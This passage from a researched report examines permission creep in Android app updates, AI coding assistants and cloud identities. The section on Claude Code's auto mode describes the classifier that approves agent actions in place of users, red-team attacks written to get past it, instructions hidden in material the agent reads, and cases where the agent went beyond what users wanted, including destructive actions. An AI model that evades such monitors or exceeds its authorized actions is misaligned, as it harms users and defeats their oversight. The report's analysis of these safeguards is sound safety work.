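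| Phone | Reading the phone's state | Placing calls | 26,430 |
| Contacts | Reading contacts | Changing contacts | 4,747 |
| SMS | Reading texts | Sending texts | 1,057 |
| Calendar | Reading the calendar | Changing the calendar | 262 |

The storage and location additions in the table gave apps little or no new access. Calciati and colleagues had pointed out that an app that can write to storage can also read it, and that an app that knows the precise location also knows the approximate one. The permission to read images probably also adds little in most cases, because Android 13 replaced the general permission to read storage with separate ones for images, video and audio, and apps had to declare the new permissions to keep reading the same files. In each of the six most common storage additions, an app with a general permission added one that the general permission already covered. Together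 with the addition of approximate location to precise location, these six make up about two-thirds of all the additions in the study.

The other additions in the table gave apps real new powers, but they were much rarer. The change from reading a calendar to editing it, which a scheduling assistant would need before it could move meetings, occurred only 262 times among more than two million apps. This is compatible with Taylor and Martinovic's finding that calendar editing was the most common addition, because an app can add calendar editing without having had any calendar access before. In that case, the permission belongs to a new group for the app, and Android asks the user.

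The match with the 17% that Calciati and colleagues found is also partly a coincidence. Their 17% came from ApkPure. They found 7% in AndroZoo, the archive that Akanji and colleagues used in their 2026 study. Calciati and colleagues had limited their AndroZoo sample to Google Play apps and to releases designed for Android 6 or later. Akanji and colleagues included several app markets and went back to 2013, when users still had to approve updates that added permissions, so some of the oldest additions may not have been silent.

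For 22.77% of the apps that gained permissions, the two versions came from different markets. The edition in one store may declare more permissions than the edition in another, in which case no user would have updated from one to the other. Akanji and colleagues point this out, and they still found the effect when they looked only at apps from Google Play. A more basic limit is that a manifest lists the permissions an app may request, not those users have granted. If a user had never approved the earlier permission, Android would have prompted them to approve the new one.

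### Changes over time

The number of apps that gained permissions within a group peaked at about 22,000 in 2016 and was between about 500 and 2,700 a year from 2022 to 2024. But the apps in this smaller group gained more permissions on average, with more than 3.5 each in both 2023 and 2024, compared with between 1.3 and 1.9 a year until 2021.

This trend is uncertain. Thirteen years with at most 22,000 apps each cannot add up to 381,026 apps, so the yearly figures must cover only part of the data. They are also counts rather than shares, so they could have fallen because the archive collected fewer apps. The higher average in 2023 and 2024 may be partly due to the splitting of the storage permission, since an app that added images, video and audio would have counted as gaining three permissions.

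Google's interventions had a clearer effect. In 2018 Google moved call logs from the phone group into their own group. It also restricted access to texts and call logs on Google Play to apps that the user had chosen as the phone's default for messages, calls or voice assistance. By 2020, additions in these two groups had fallen to 155 a year, 80% below their 2017 level. An ordinary Google Play app could no longer easily follow the texting example above, although the restriction does not apply to other stores.

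Google dealt with the groups that had caused concern but did not change the general rule. Its later privacy measures, such as one-time permissions and the expiry of unused permissions, did not change it either.

### Malware and ordinary apps

Akanji and colleagues also examined whether malicious apps gained permissions in this way more often than other apps. They used VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs, and counted an app as malware if at least 20 of the programs flagged any version of it. The odds of having gained permissions this way were 1.35 times as high for malware as for other apps. Their counts imply that about 21.5% of the malware had gained permissions within a group, compared with 17% of other apps. The odds remained higher for malware when they required fewer or more antivirus programs to agree.

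Malware may simply declare more permissions, which gives it more permission groups in which to add others. Among apps with similar numbers of permissions, the odds ratio fell to 1.05 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.08). Most of the original difference therefore came from the number of permissions.

The average odds ratio of 1.05 combines opposite results. Among apps with 24 or more permissions, malware had about twice the odds of gaining one silently that other apps had. Among apps with fewer permissions, the ratio was between 0.70 and 0.93, so malware gained them silently less often than other apps. Akanji and colleagues describe the rates in these smaller apps as "comparable", but a ratio of 0.70 seems too low for that description. The adjustment is also flawed, because each new permission increases an app's total and can move the app into a higher category.

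Of the apps that gained permissions, 98.4% did not count as malware. A security team trying to detect silent growth would miss almost all of them if it looked only for malicious apps. The exception was the SMS group, where the researchers put the share of malware among apps that gained permissions at 72.6%.

Apps can also pass access to one another. A developer can create a custom permission to protect an app's stored data, but unless the developer chooses a stricter setting, Android grants that permission to any app that declares it, without asking the user. Akanji and colleagues found 307 pairs of apps from different developers in which one app contained code to reach the other's data in this way. They tested 39 of these pairs on Android 16, using a probe app with no dangerous permissions, and retrieved the data every time. In 12 cases the data consisted of contacts, so a user who had allowed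 one app to read the phone's contacts had in effect allowed another developer's app to read them too.

### Coarse revocation

A user who discovers an unwanted permission usually cannot remove only that permission. Android's settings have one switch for each group, so a user who wants to stop the login-code app from sending texts must also stop it from reading them, which makes the app useless. De Luca and Luna confirmed in their model that revoking a group always removes every permission in it.

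The mismatch is clearest for media. Android 16 can ask specifically whether an app may see the user's photos. If the user agrees and a later update adds the video permission, Android grants that too. The settings, however, have only one switch for both, labeled "Photos and videos". Akanji and colleagues compare this to a ratchet, because an update can add permissions one at a time but the user can only revoke them all together.

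The user would also have to look at the permission settings. According to AICP's copy of the Google guide, these settings exist mainly to let users revisit their choices, but few do.

### A monitor for app updates

Akanji and colleagues built an app that tells users when another app's permissions have grown. It relies only on functions that Android offers to ordinary apps, so it works on an unmodified phone. The procedure is short:

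1. Save the list of permissions that each installed app declares.
2. Wait for the signal that Android sends out after an installation or update.
3. Read the new version's list and cross out every permission that was on the saved list.
4. Look up the group of each permission that remains.
5. If the group is new to the app, do nothing, because Android will ask the user.
6. If the user has already granted the group, show a notification with a link to the app's settings. Do this no more than once for each version.
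7. Save the new list for the next comparison.

In the texting example, the saved list contains READ_SMS and the new list contains READ_SMS and SEND_SMS. The comparison leaves only SEND_SMS, which belongs to a group the user has already granted, so the monitor shows a notification.

The fifth step reduces the number of notifications. Without it, the monitor would report every new permission, including those Android was about to show a prompt for anyway, and users would probably soon ignore the reports. But the step depends on an accurate list of permission groups, which somebody has to update whenever Google changes the groups.

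The researchers ran the monitor for 96 days on one Google Pixel 7 with Android 16 and 214 installed apps. It recorded 23 events in 13 apps, roughly one every four days. Three of the apps, for social media, short videos and photo sharing, had more than a billion installations each. Others came with the phone's software. A typical notification told the user that an app had gained permission to read images and suggested a review in the settings.

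The researchers estimated the burden on other users by assuming that every installed app would gain one permission a year. Someone with 80 apps would then receive about 1.5 notifications a week, and someone with 365 apps about one a day. The assumption seems cautious, since the trial phone produced only about 0.4 events per app per year.

The trial shows that such a monitor can work without sending its user too many notifications. But it involved only one phone and one selection of apps, and the researchers did not study whether people would read the notifications or act on them. The monitor also cannot prevent an automatic grant, and users who object still have only the same coarse switch. If most additions on a typical phone resemble those in the archive, many notifications will concern permissions that change little. A better version could rank notifications, placing a new right to send,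 call or edit above a new right to read files that the app could already read.

### What applies to AI assistants

Android users and users of AI assistants can both approve a category whose contents someone else decides. Google decides which permissions belong to Android's nearby devices group. In Microsoft's case, a company's earlier decision to allow agents could also cover a new agent that declines meetings. In both cases the approval is real, but it was given before the ability it now covers was added.

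Even when a user has approved the exact permission an app needs, the app's later use of it may not match what the user expects. After the first approval, Android usually grants later requests for the same permission automatically. Beresford and co-authors at the University of Porto asked 93 people about such requests in everyday use and collected 65,261 decisions. They found a strong mismatch between what the apps did and what people expected, apparently because people's decisions depend on the situation as well as the permission. Similarly, a user might be happy for an assistant to edit the calendar during a conversation but surprised when it does so overnight.

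Android's permission groups can also turn approval to read data into approval to change it. Google grouped permissions by subject, so the calendar group combines the harmless-looking right to read appointments with the right to change them. An assistant whose settings offer only "calendar access" has the same weakness. If the user agrees so that it can find free times, that approval will later cover moving meetings. Separate approvals for reading and editing would prevent this and let the user withdraw one without losing the other.

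The Android monitor, however, depends on the manifest, and AI assistants may have nothing equivalent for autonomy. An Android developer has to declare SEND_SMS in the manifest, because Android will not grant a permission that isn't listed there. The manifest therefore lists every permission the app can be granted, and any program on the phone that can read it can compare it with the previous version. Nothing similar forces a vendor to declare that its assistant has stopped asking before it acts.

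The monitor would report nothing when the calendar feature went from moving meetings after a click to moving them by default, because no permissions would remain after the third step. It might not even start the comparison, since a vendor can change a default on its own servers without installing anything on the user's device.

The procedure would still work with a better list, one that recorded what triggers each action and whether a person approves it first. Comparing two versions of an assistant would then show that the trigger had changed from "after a click" to "whenever two meetings clash".

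## How defaults and habitual approval remove the human check

An assistant may stop asking before it acts because the vendor changes a default, or because users tell it to stop asking about one kind of action after another until few questions remain. Both happened in 2026 to Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic that writes software by editing files and running commands on the user's computer, and Anthropic published figures on both.

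A user who tells Claude Code to stop asking for approval usually leaves a record that an auditor can find later, such as a rule in a settings file. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code takes its starting mode from the launch command, then from the settings files, and otherwise from a built-in default. If the vendor changes that default and the user never chose a mode, the settings files stay the same. To detect the change, an auditor has to compare versions of the product or check how sessions actually start.

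The names in the settings can also mislead. The value "default" selects Manual mode, in which Claude Code asks before most edits, commands and network requests. Manual is no longer the default, so a settings file with the value "default" now selects a different mode from the one a new user gets.

### Approval granted bit by bit

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared new and experienced Claude Code users while Manual was still the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%. Anthropic attributes the gradual rise to growing trust, and partly to users changing the manual approval setting they had all started with.

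Interruptions also rose with experience. Users with around ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn is one stretch of work, from when Claude starts until it stops. Anthropic concludes that people supervise differently as they gain experience, moving from approving each step to letting the software run and stepping in when something needs redirecting. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* played down the increase, saying experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both interpretations fit the numbers, since the rate nearly doubled but experienced users still left about 91% of turns uninterrupted.

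An approval also comes before the action, whereas an interruption can only stop what hasn't happened yet, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). The next most common reason was that Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). Stopping a dangerous command was not among the common reasons, though some of the corrections may have stopped one.

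The study can't show how much any one person's habits changed. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to stay, and may have been more trusting from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input and so produce more interruptions.

By June 2026, many users had also written standing approvals into their settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions that control a computer) run without a permission prompt, and that this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed everything run through a programming language such as Python. If these are shares of all active users, as their sum of 48% suggests,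 nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. In addition, 62% of users had either used a mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode.

A rule that allows all Python commands is almost as broad as one that allows everything, because Python can delete files, send data over the internet and start other programs. A developer who is tired of approving the same test script might add such a rule. Claude could then write a short script for almost anything it would otherwise have had to ask about, even though the developer never decided that it should work unsupervised. This resembles an Android user's approval of a permission group, except that here the user wrote the rule.

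These approvals are not silent in the way a changed default is, because the user adds each rule. A rule is good evidence that the user decided to allow the cases they had in mind. But the escalation happens as rules accumulate, and a reviewer who looks at them one at a time may find each one reasonable. A reviewer therefore needs the full set of rules, the dates the user added them, and the actions they permit together. In a company, the reviewer also has to ask whether the employee was entitled to grant these approvals.

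### From an option to the default

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model, called the classifier, decides whether to approve actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it on March 24 as a research preview for the Team plan. An administrator had to approve the mode first, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*, and a developer then had to launch Claude Code with a special option and switch to auto mode. On July 10, Anthropic made it generally available to all users.

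On August 7, Anthropic announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. Hall (2026) confirmed in *PSA* on August 14 that the change had taken effect. Customers on the Enterprise plan, and those who use Claude through Anthropic's API or a cloud provider, still had to opt in, but Anthropic planned to change their default within about a month. Since version 2.1.283, auto mode has been the built-in default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code on every plan and provider.

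On November 23, Ganglani wrote in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules* (2026) that Anthropic had "quietly" made auto mode the default on every plan. "Quietly" fits Anthropic's next step, in October, better than its August announcement, which was a 16-minute read and gave a week's warning. On October 22, Anthropic added a short update to the top of the August post, saying that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. These apps serve people who may never write code. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) cover changes as small as optional break reminders but have no entry for the new default in October or November, so a customer who relied on them would have missed the change.

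According to the same release notes, Anthropic gave Claude tools in July to send email and manage calendar events through Microsoft 365. Before anyone in an organization could use them, an administrator had to consent to the wider set of Microsoft permissions, and an administrator also had to enable the tools. In October, Anthropic replaced the approval prompt before each action with an automated check on Team plans, without requiring customers to agree first. An organization that had enabled calendar editing in July could have gone from approving each edit to approving none, unless its settings still required approval, even though its Microsoft permissions had not changed.

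A default can also change when the vendor replaces the part of the product that contains it. Claude in Chrome is a browser extension that lets Claude click and type on websites. In an earlier edition of Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, users in manual mode approved a plan that listed the websites Claude would visit and its approach. A later edition describes a new side panel, already in use on Max and Team plans, in which "Automatically approve" is the default. Even users who switch back to manual approval no longer get a plan to approve at the start, although Claude asks before each action. The panel saves their choice of mode for later sessions.

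### Who was told and whose settings stayed

Anthropic did not treat all Claude Code users alike:

| Customer's situation | Notice of the change | Starting mode afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pro, Max, Ultra or Team user who had never set a mode | A notice inside the product | Auto |
| User on one of these plans who had set another mode | In some cases, a one-time question about switching | The user's own choice, unless they agreed to switch |
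| Team whose administrator had fixed a mode | No change to announce | The administrator's choice |
| Enterprise customer | Anthropic promised to notify administrators beforehand | Auto, unless a setting specifies another mode |
| Organization using Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US law on health data | A terminal message that auto mode isn't the default there | Manual, unless a setting specifies another mode |

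People who had never set a mode were the least protected, although some of them may have left the setting alone because they were happy with Manual. They saw the notice once at the top of a terminal session, or in VS Code until they dismissed it. In both cases they could keep working, and the new mode applied. According to the October update, Enterprise administrators would get an email, but the update did not mention a notice for individual users of the other apps.

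Anthropic's promise to keep existing settings also has an exception. To prevent a downloaded project from switching its users to auto mode, Claude Code ignores a request for auto mode in a project's settings file and applies the built-in default instead of the mode in the user's personal settings. This was harmless while the built-in default was Manual. Under the rules Anthropic now documents, a user who chose Manual could open a project that requests auto mode and start in auto mode.

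Users who kept Manual mode may also leave it while working. When Claude Code asks to run a shell command, the options now include "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which approves the command and stops most permission prompts for the rest of the session. A user who approves a plan sees a similar option, "Yes, and use auto mode". The labels are clear, so choosing either option is an explicit decision, but it covers all later actions when the user was asked about only one. A user who approves nearly everything by reflex might well choose auto mode the same way.

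### The case for an automated check

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, the figure was 97%. Anthropic blames approval fatigue, in which people see so many requests that they stop paying close attention to them. The approval rate alone doesn't prove this, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve most of them too.

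Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that people do look when the question is worth their time. Rejecting a plan is also the normal way to request changes, though, so many of these rejections are probably revisions and the comparison is a bit generous.

Auto mode handles each action in roughly this order:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules. A rule can allow an action, block it or require a question. Very broad rules, such as one that allows all Python commands, don't count in auto mode.
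2. It lets Claude read files and edit those in the project folder, with a few exceptions.
3. It sends most other actions to the classifier, which looks for anything destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment, and for actions that go beyond the request.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives a reason and looks for a safer way, or asks the user.
5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

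The classifier reads the user's messages and the commands Claude proposes to run. Anthropic removed Claude's explanations of those commands from the input so that Claude could not influence the classifier toward a bad decision. Anthropic also removed the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might hide instructions.

On Feng and colleagues' scale, auto mode is closest to L4, because the software consults the user mainly when it cannot proceed alone. For some users, however, the new default added supervision. For example, if a developer had a broad rule that let Python commands run unchecked, auto mode now sends those commands to the classifier. If that developer returns to Manual mode to be safer, the rule applies again and the commands run unchecked.

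Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

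Testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed. Together, they would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, so tired reviewers added almost nothing.

The experiment is convincing about fatigue, since performance fell within sessions, but the 13.6% may not carry over to real work. The testers were paid to finish tasks in a disposable environment and had no code of their own to lose, so they had little reason to refuse anything. Developers whose employer's database was at risk might read more carefully. The experiment also compared the classifier with frequent, low-value prompts. It did not test prompting rarely and only about consequential actions, which might work better, as the figures on plans tentatively suggest.

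The commands in the experiment were also clearly dangerous, and real cases can be more ambiguous. In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. It also mistakenly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic wrote then that auto mode was meant for people who would otherwise skip permission checks, and for tasks where careful approval wasn't worth the effort. For someone who carefully approves every action, Anthropic called the switch "arguably a regression". Five months later both groups got the same default, although Anthropic had strengthened the classifier by then. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

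Anthropic also examined real sessions from May to June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, and that the user had not explicitly requested, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

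These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic did not report how often its systems flagged each kind. Suppose they flagged one in a thousand manual sessions but three in a thousand auto mode sessions, perhaps because the latter ran longer. Then about six of every 100,000 manual sessions would involve serious harm, compared with seven of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, and auto mode would have no advantage. The true flagging rates may be very different, but the comparison depends on them. People also chose their own mode at the time, so those who used auto mode may have had different tasks or habits. And a "manual" session may have included commands that a standing rule allowed without showing anyone a prompt.

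Outside testers found further support and some limits. The AI safety group Apollo Research wrote attacks to get past the classifier, and after improvements the share it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, hid malicious instructions in material that Claude would read and ran each of 72 scenarios ten times. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. But even with permission checks bypassed, attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the models themselves accounted for most of this resistance.

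The evidence makes it likely that auto mode is safer than approving actions out of habit. The evidence that it is safer than attentive review is much weaker, and Anthropic's own statement in March suggests that it may not be.

### Safer operation without valid authorization

Even if all these figures hold in everyday use, they don't show that customers authorized the new default. The safety data give customers a good reason to agree to auto mode, but showing that they did agree requires separate evidence.

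In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, Dutch blogger Vonk (2026) describes switching to auto mode himself in June, knowing what it did and accepting responsibility for any mistakes. In August the same behavior became the default, which, he pointed out, also applies to everyone who never thought about it.

The August change was therefore silent for only some customers. Users who accepted the one-time offer to switch made an explicit choice, but those who saw the notice and kept typing did not.

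Hightower (2026) warned on the day of the change that an internal control stating "the developer approves each action" would no longer be accurate unless the team had already set its own default. If a company had promised such approval to its auditors or customers, that promise would now be false, even if the classifier caught more dangerous commands than the company's developers did.

The classifier also uses different criteria from a person. It checks mainly for danger, and on Anthropic's severity scale a fully reversible local action scores zero. A person may refuse a request simply because they don't want the thing done. For example, a check for danger alone might reasonably let an agent reschedule a meeting, since the change is easy to undo and destroys nothing, even though the user would have said no.

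Auto mode also weakens a check separate from permission prompts, Claude's own stops to ask questions. The February study found that Claude often stopped on its own to ask a question, and on complex tasks did so more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic called such stops an important kind of oversight. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. Customers who accepted the new default to see fewer permission prompts can therefore also expect Claude to check less often what they want.

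A user can withdraw permission in conversation, for example by telling Claude not to publish any changes yet, and the classifier will then block that action. But the classifier finds the instruction by rereading the conversation each time, so the restriction may be lost if Claude Code condenses a long conversation and drops the instruction. Anthropic recommends a written rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee. The classifier is stricter about approvals given in conversation. The user has to name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous, and the approval normally covers one action.

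The old prompts were still a poor authorization record. If people approve 97% of requests and refuse only a small share of the dangerous ones, a log of their clicks is evidence that somebody was at the keyboard but little evidence of what they decided. The check Anthropic removed had already mostly stopped working for users who clicked by reflex, but it was a real loss for those who read the prompts. A log that records only "approved" can't be used to distinguish the two groups.

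### Whether a predicted consent is a consent

Some researchers want software to learn what a user would allow and then decide on the user's behalf. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues argue that an AI agent needs too many pieces of personal data for its user to approve each one. They asked 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant. For each request, such as sharing their date of birth with a travel service, participants could answer "always", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never".

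The researchers then built a model to predict these answers. It combines a language model, which generalizes from a few of the user's earlier decisions, with a method that learns from people who made similar choices. It was right 85.1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when only high-confidence predictions were used, but this left some requests undecided. With no record of the user's decisions, accuracy was 66.9%, and decisions from one to four earlier tasks added 10.8 percentage points.

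An agent that matches its user's decisions 85.1% of the time and handles 20 requests a day would decide about three of them differently from the user. These errors would probably be more common where mistakes do more harm, because people's answers are harder to predict there. About 85% of participants gave the same answer to every request about entertainment or the smart home, but only 32% to 44% did so for shopping, finance and travel.

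Even a model that predicted users' decisions perfectly would reproduce their mistakes, because it learns from what they click. Participants frequently shared data that the task didn't require, and only 3% never did. When they wrongly believed that an unnecessary item was needed, they shared it about 78% of the time. Even when they recognized it as unnecessary, they shared it about 38% of the time. As an extreme example, a program that approved every Claude Code permission prompt without examining it would match users' decisions 97% of the time.

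A defender of predicted permissions could argue that the user consents to the predictor, just as people authorize decisions by assistants and spouses who know their tastes. Wu and colleagues also assume that users keep control over whether to accept the predictor's decisions. This argument seems right within limits. A user who knowingly turns the predictor on for music and lighting, for example, gives a standing instruction that authorizes its decisions in those areas, including some wrong ones.

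When a user tells a product to act on predicted approvals, its authority comes from that instruction, not from the predictions. A prediction that someone would agree is evidence about them, but they haven't consented until they actually agree, and they may refuse for a reason their earlier decisions don't reveal. The gap between prediction and consent is widest for a new user, whose predicted answers are based entirely on other people's choices. If a vendor turned the predictor on by default, it would have only an estimate that the user would agree to the predictor and to each decision, without consent to either.

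Anthropic's classifier has a related problem, although it reads the user's instructions instead of forecasting answers. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. It treated what Anthropic calls "approval-shaped evidence", such as a request to "clean up" some proposed changes to the code, as consent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but had not found a fix that did more good than harm.

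Predictions can still be useful without replacing consent. Software could use them to decide which questions to ask the user first, or to hold back a request that the user would probably refuse. Wrongly holding back a request causes a delay, whereas data sent to the wrong company is hard to get back. If software does act on a predicted approval, its log should record a prediction rather than an approval, along with the instruction that allowed it. Otherwise the software will record its guesses as the user's decisions and base later predictions on them.

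## Comparing access granted with access used in cloud systems

The Android studies compared the permissions of one app version with those of the next. In cloud systems, where companies rent computing power and storage from providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google, an administrator can also compare the permissions a program holds with the ones it uses, because the provider can log the program's requests. This comparison produces a list of unused permissions, which the program could start using without asking anybody for more access.

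### Identities and the permissions gap

A cloud provider checks each request against the permissions of the *identity* that makes it. An identity can belong to a person or to software, such as an app or script. A software identity is called a *workload identity* and lets the software act under its own name. An administrator sets an identity's permissions in a *policy*, a document that lists the operations the identity may perform and the resources, such as files or databases, it may perform them on.

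Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* calls the difference between permissions granted and permissions used the "permissions gap". Suppose an administrator gave 40 permissions to a program that books meeting rooms, and the log shows that it used 6 of them in the past 90 days. The gap is the other 34, and the program used 15% of its access.

The program needs one of the 34 permissions only to export the year's bookings to the accounting department every December 31. It therefore needs 7 permissions in total, and 33 are surplus. But a 90-day log includes the export only until the end of March, so for the rest of the year this permission looks surplus too.

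Kazdagli, Tiwari and Kumar (2022), in *Using Constraint Programming and Graph Representation Learning*, call permissions that an identity holds but never uses "dormant". They say these permissions accumulate because administrators grant each group of identities everything that any member needs, and rarely trim policies that go out of date as employees change teams and new services arrive.

The provider can also widen access without the customer doing anything. A policy may contain a wildcard, such as one that allows every operation in S3, AWS's file storage. A wildcard for a service also covers operations AWS adds to it later, and *IAM Policy Autopilot* (Filieri, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) reports that AWS added 1,760 operations across its services in 2025. Many customers also rely on "managed" policies, which AWS writes and updates. In December 2021, AWS mistakenly added the right to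 read stored files to a managed policy for its support service, which was meant to have access only to descriptive data. An Android app's access can grow in a similar way when Google adds a permission to a group.

### What the published percentages count

Microsoft's 2023 report found that identities used 1% of the permissions they held, based on more than 500 risk assessments of customers' systems on the AWS, Microsoft and Google clouds. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* put the share at 2%, and at 3% for workload identities alone. It covered 209 million identities belonging to customers of one Microsoft product, Entra Permissions Management. Neither report explains how Microsoft averaged across identities.

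The 1% figure probably reflects how often companies grant full access more than how much unused access an ordinary program has. More than half of the identities in the 2023 report were "super admins" with access to everything, and more than 60% of all identities had used none of their permissions in 90 days. The three clouds had over 40,000 permissions between them. Even a very active administrator who held all of them and used 400 different ones in three months would have used only 1%.

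The 2024 report mentions "51,000 permissions granted" to the 209 million identities, but this must be the number of different permissions that exist, since most identities would otherwise hold none. It also reports ten workload identities for every human one, yet its counts of 174.3 million workload identities and 34.5 million human ones give a ratio of about five. The rise from 1% to 2% is weak evidence of improvement, because the customers differed and both figures are rounded.

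Oso's newer *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) measures access to business applications. It covers 2.4 million users with 3.6 billion permissions, an average of 1,500 each, and found that employees used 4% of them in 90 days. Oso sells permission controls for AI agents, and *The 96% Blind Spot* (2026), its announcement of the results with the security company Cyera, presents the unused 96% as a danger when agents inherit employees' access. The danger is real, but the 4% can't be compared with the 2% figure for cloud identities, because application permissions and cloud permissions are different kinds of access.

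Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026) found that 18% of organizations had at least one role that AWS's AI services could assume and that carried serious excess permissions. A *role* is a set of permissions that a person or program can assume when needed. An organization with one such role counts the same as one with hundreds, so the 18% does not measure the size of the gap between access granted and access used.

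### What became of the Permission Creep Index

Microsoft also scored the gap between the permissions an identity held and those it used. The score, called the Permission Creep Index, took into account the identity's access to high-risk resources. Two programs with 34 unused permissions each would presumably score differently if one could only list files and the other could delete databases.

The index no longer appears in Microsoft's products. In April 2025, *Important change announcement* (Dadzie, 2025) stated that Microsoft would retire Entra Permissions Management, which it did on November 1 after one postponement. Dadzie promised that the index would continue in Defender for Cloud, another security product. But Microsoft announced in December that it was dropping the index there too, and the change took effect on February 2, 2026, according to the product's release notes.

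Defender for Cloud previously looked for identities that had not signed in for 45 days, but now looks for roles that an identity has not used for 90 days. On AWS, this check excludes serverless and compute identities, which belong to programs, so an administrator would need another tool to find dormant software there. A company could use any tool to continue comparing granted and used permissions if it had saved the lists of both, but not if it had kept only its index scores.

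### Deriving a policy from logs

An administrator who wants to close the gap needs a smaller policy that still lets the program work. One way to get it is to start from what the program has done. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation* describes the procedure:

1. The administrator chooses an identity, a period of up to 90 days and the log to analyze.
2. Access Analyzer finds the identity's requests and notes which services and operations it used.
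3. It drafts a policy. For some services the draft lists individual operations. For others it names only the service, and the administrator has to add the operations.
4. The administrator edits the draft, for example by replacing placeholders with the names of particular databases.
5. The administrator attaches the new policy and removes the old one.

The last step matters because AWS combines the permissions in all of an identity's policies. If the administrator attaches the new policy but forgets to detach the old one, the room-booking program still has 40 permissions.

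The result also depends on when the administrator runs the analysis. If they analyze the room-booking program in February, the policy covers the export, but a policy generated in June omits it, and the program fails on December 31.

The drafts omit some ordinary activity regardless of the date. Access Analyzer doesn't identify individual operations on stored files, and AWS's log doesn't track the use of PassRole, a permission to hand a role to another service. Access Analyzer also reads requests that AWS refused, so a draft could apparently include an operation that the program attempted but was never allowed to perform. AWS tells customers not to use the feature for auditing.

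A log also doesn't show whether a program should have done what it did. If a faulty update makes the room-booking program list every employee's account each night, a policy based on the log will continue to allow this.

### Deriving a policy from source code

The alternative is to read the program. Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, built a tool called PrivLess that infers from source code which permissions an application needs. They designed it for serverless applications, which consist of small functions that the cloud provider runs when something happens, such as a customer uploading a photo. PrivLess works as follows:

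1. It finds the functions in the application's configuration file and follows each one's calls through the rest of the code.
2. It collects every call to an AWS service, with its parameters.
3. It looks up the permission each call requires. Reading a file takes one permission, for example, while reading an older version of the file takes another. No provider publishes a complete list, so the researchers compiled one from AWS's programming tools and documentation.
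4. It drops any permission that the developer never granted, on the assumption that the application already works without it.
5. It restores some granted permissions that the code search may have missed. The function must already use the service in question, no other function in the application may visibly need the permission, and a function that only reads cannot regain the right to write.
6. It counts whatever else the developer granted as excess.

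For the room-booking program, this method would keep the permission for the year-end export even in June, because the export code exists whether or not it has run. But PrivLess can miss calls that go through another company's library, and it cannot detect requests that bypass AWS's programming tools. Behavior determined only at run time causes similar problems. For example, if the program reads an operation's name from a settings file when it starts, the code alone doesn't show which permission it will need.

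AI agents would make this worse, since a model chooses its tools at run time. If the code contains a call for each tool, the analysis will treat every tool as necessary, including those the model never uses. If the agent gets its tools from another server at startup, the analysis may find none of them.

The two methods therefore fail in different places:

| Case | Policy derived from logs | Policy derived from code |
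|---|---|---|
| Year-end export, analyzed in June | Omits the permission | Keeps it |
| Call through an outside library | Keeps the permission if the log identifies the call | May omit it |
| Operation chosen at run time | Keeps the permission if the log shows its use | May omit it |
| Old feature that nobody uses | Omits the permission | Keeps it while the code remains |
| Nightly job that nobody authorized | Keeps the permission | Keeps it |

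In November 2025, AWS released its own code-based tool, IAM Policy Autopilot, as open-source software that AI coding assistants can call while they write an application (AWS, 2025). The tool also accounts for some permissions that don't appear in the code. For instance, when a program stores a file in encrypted form, S3 requests a key from a second service on the program's behalf, and the program needs permission for that request too.

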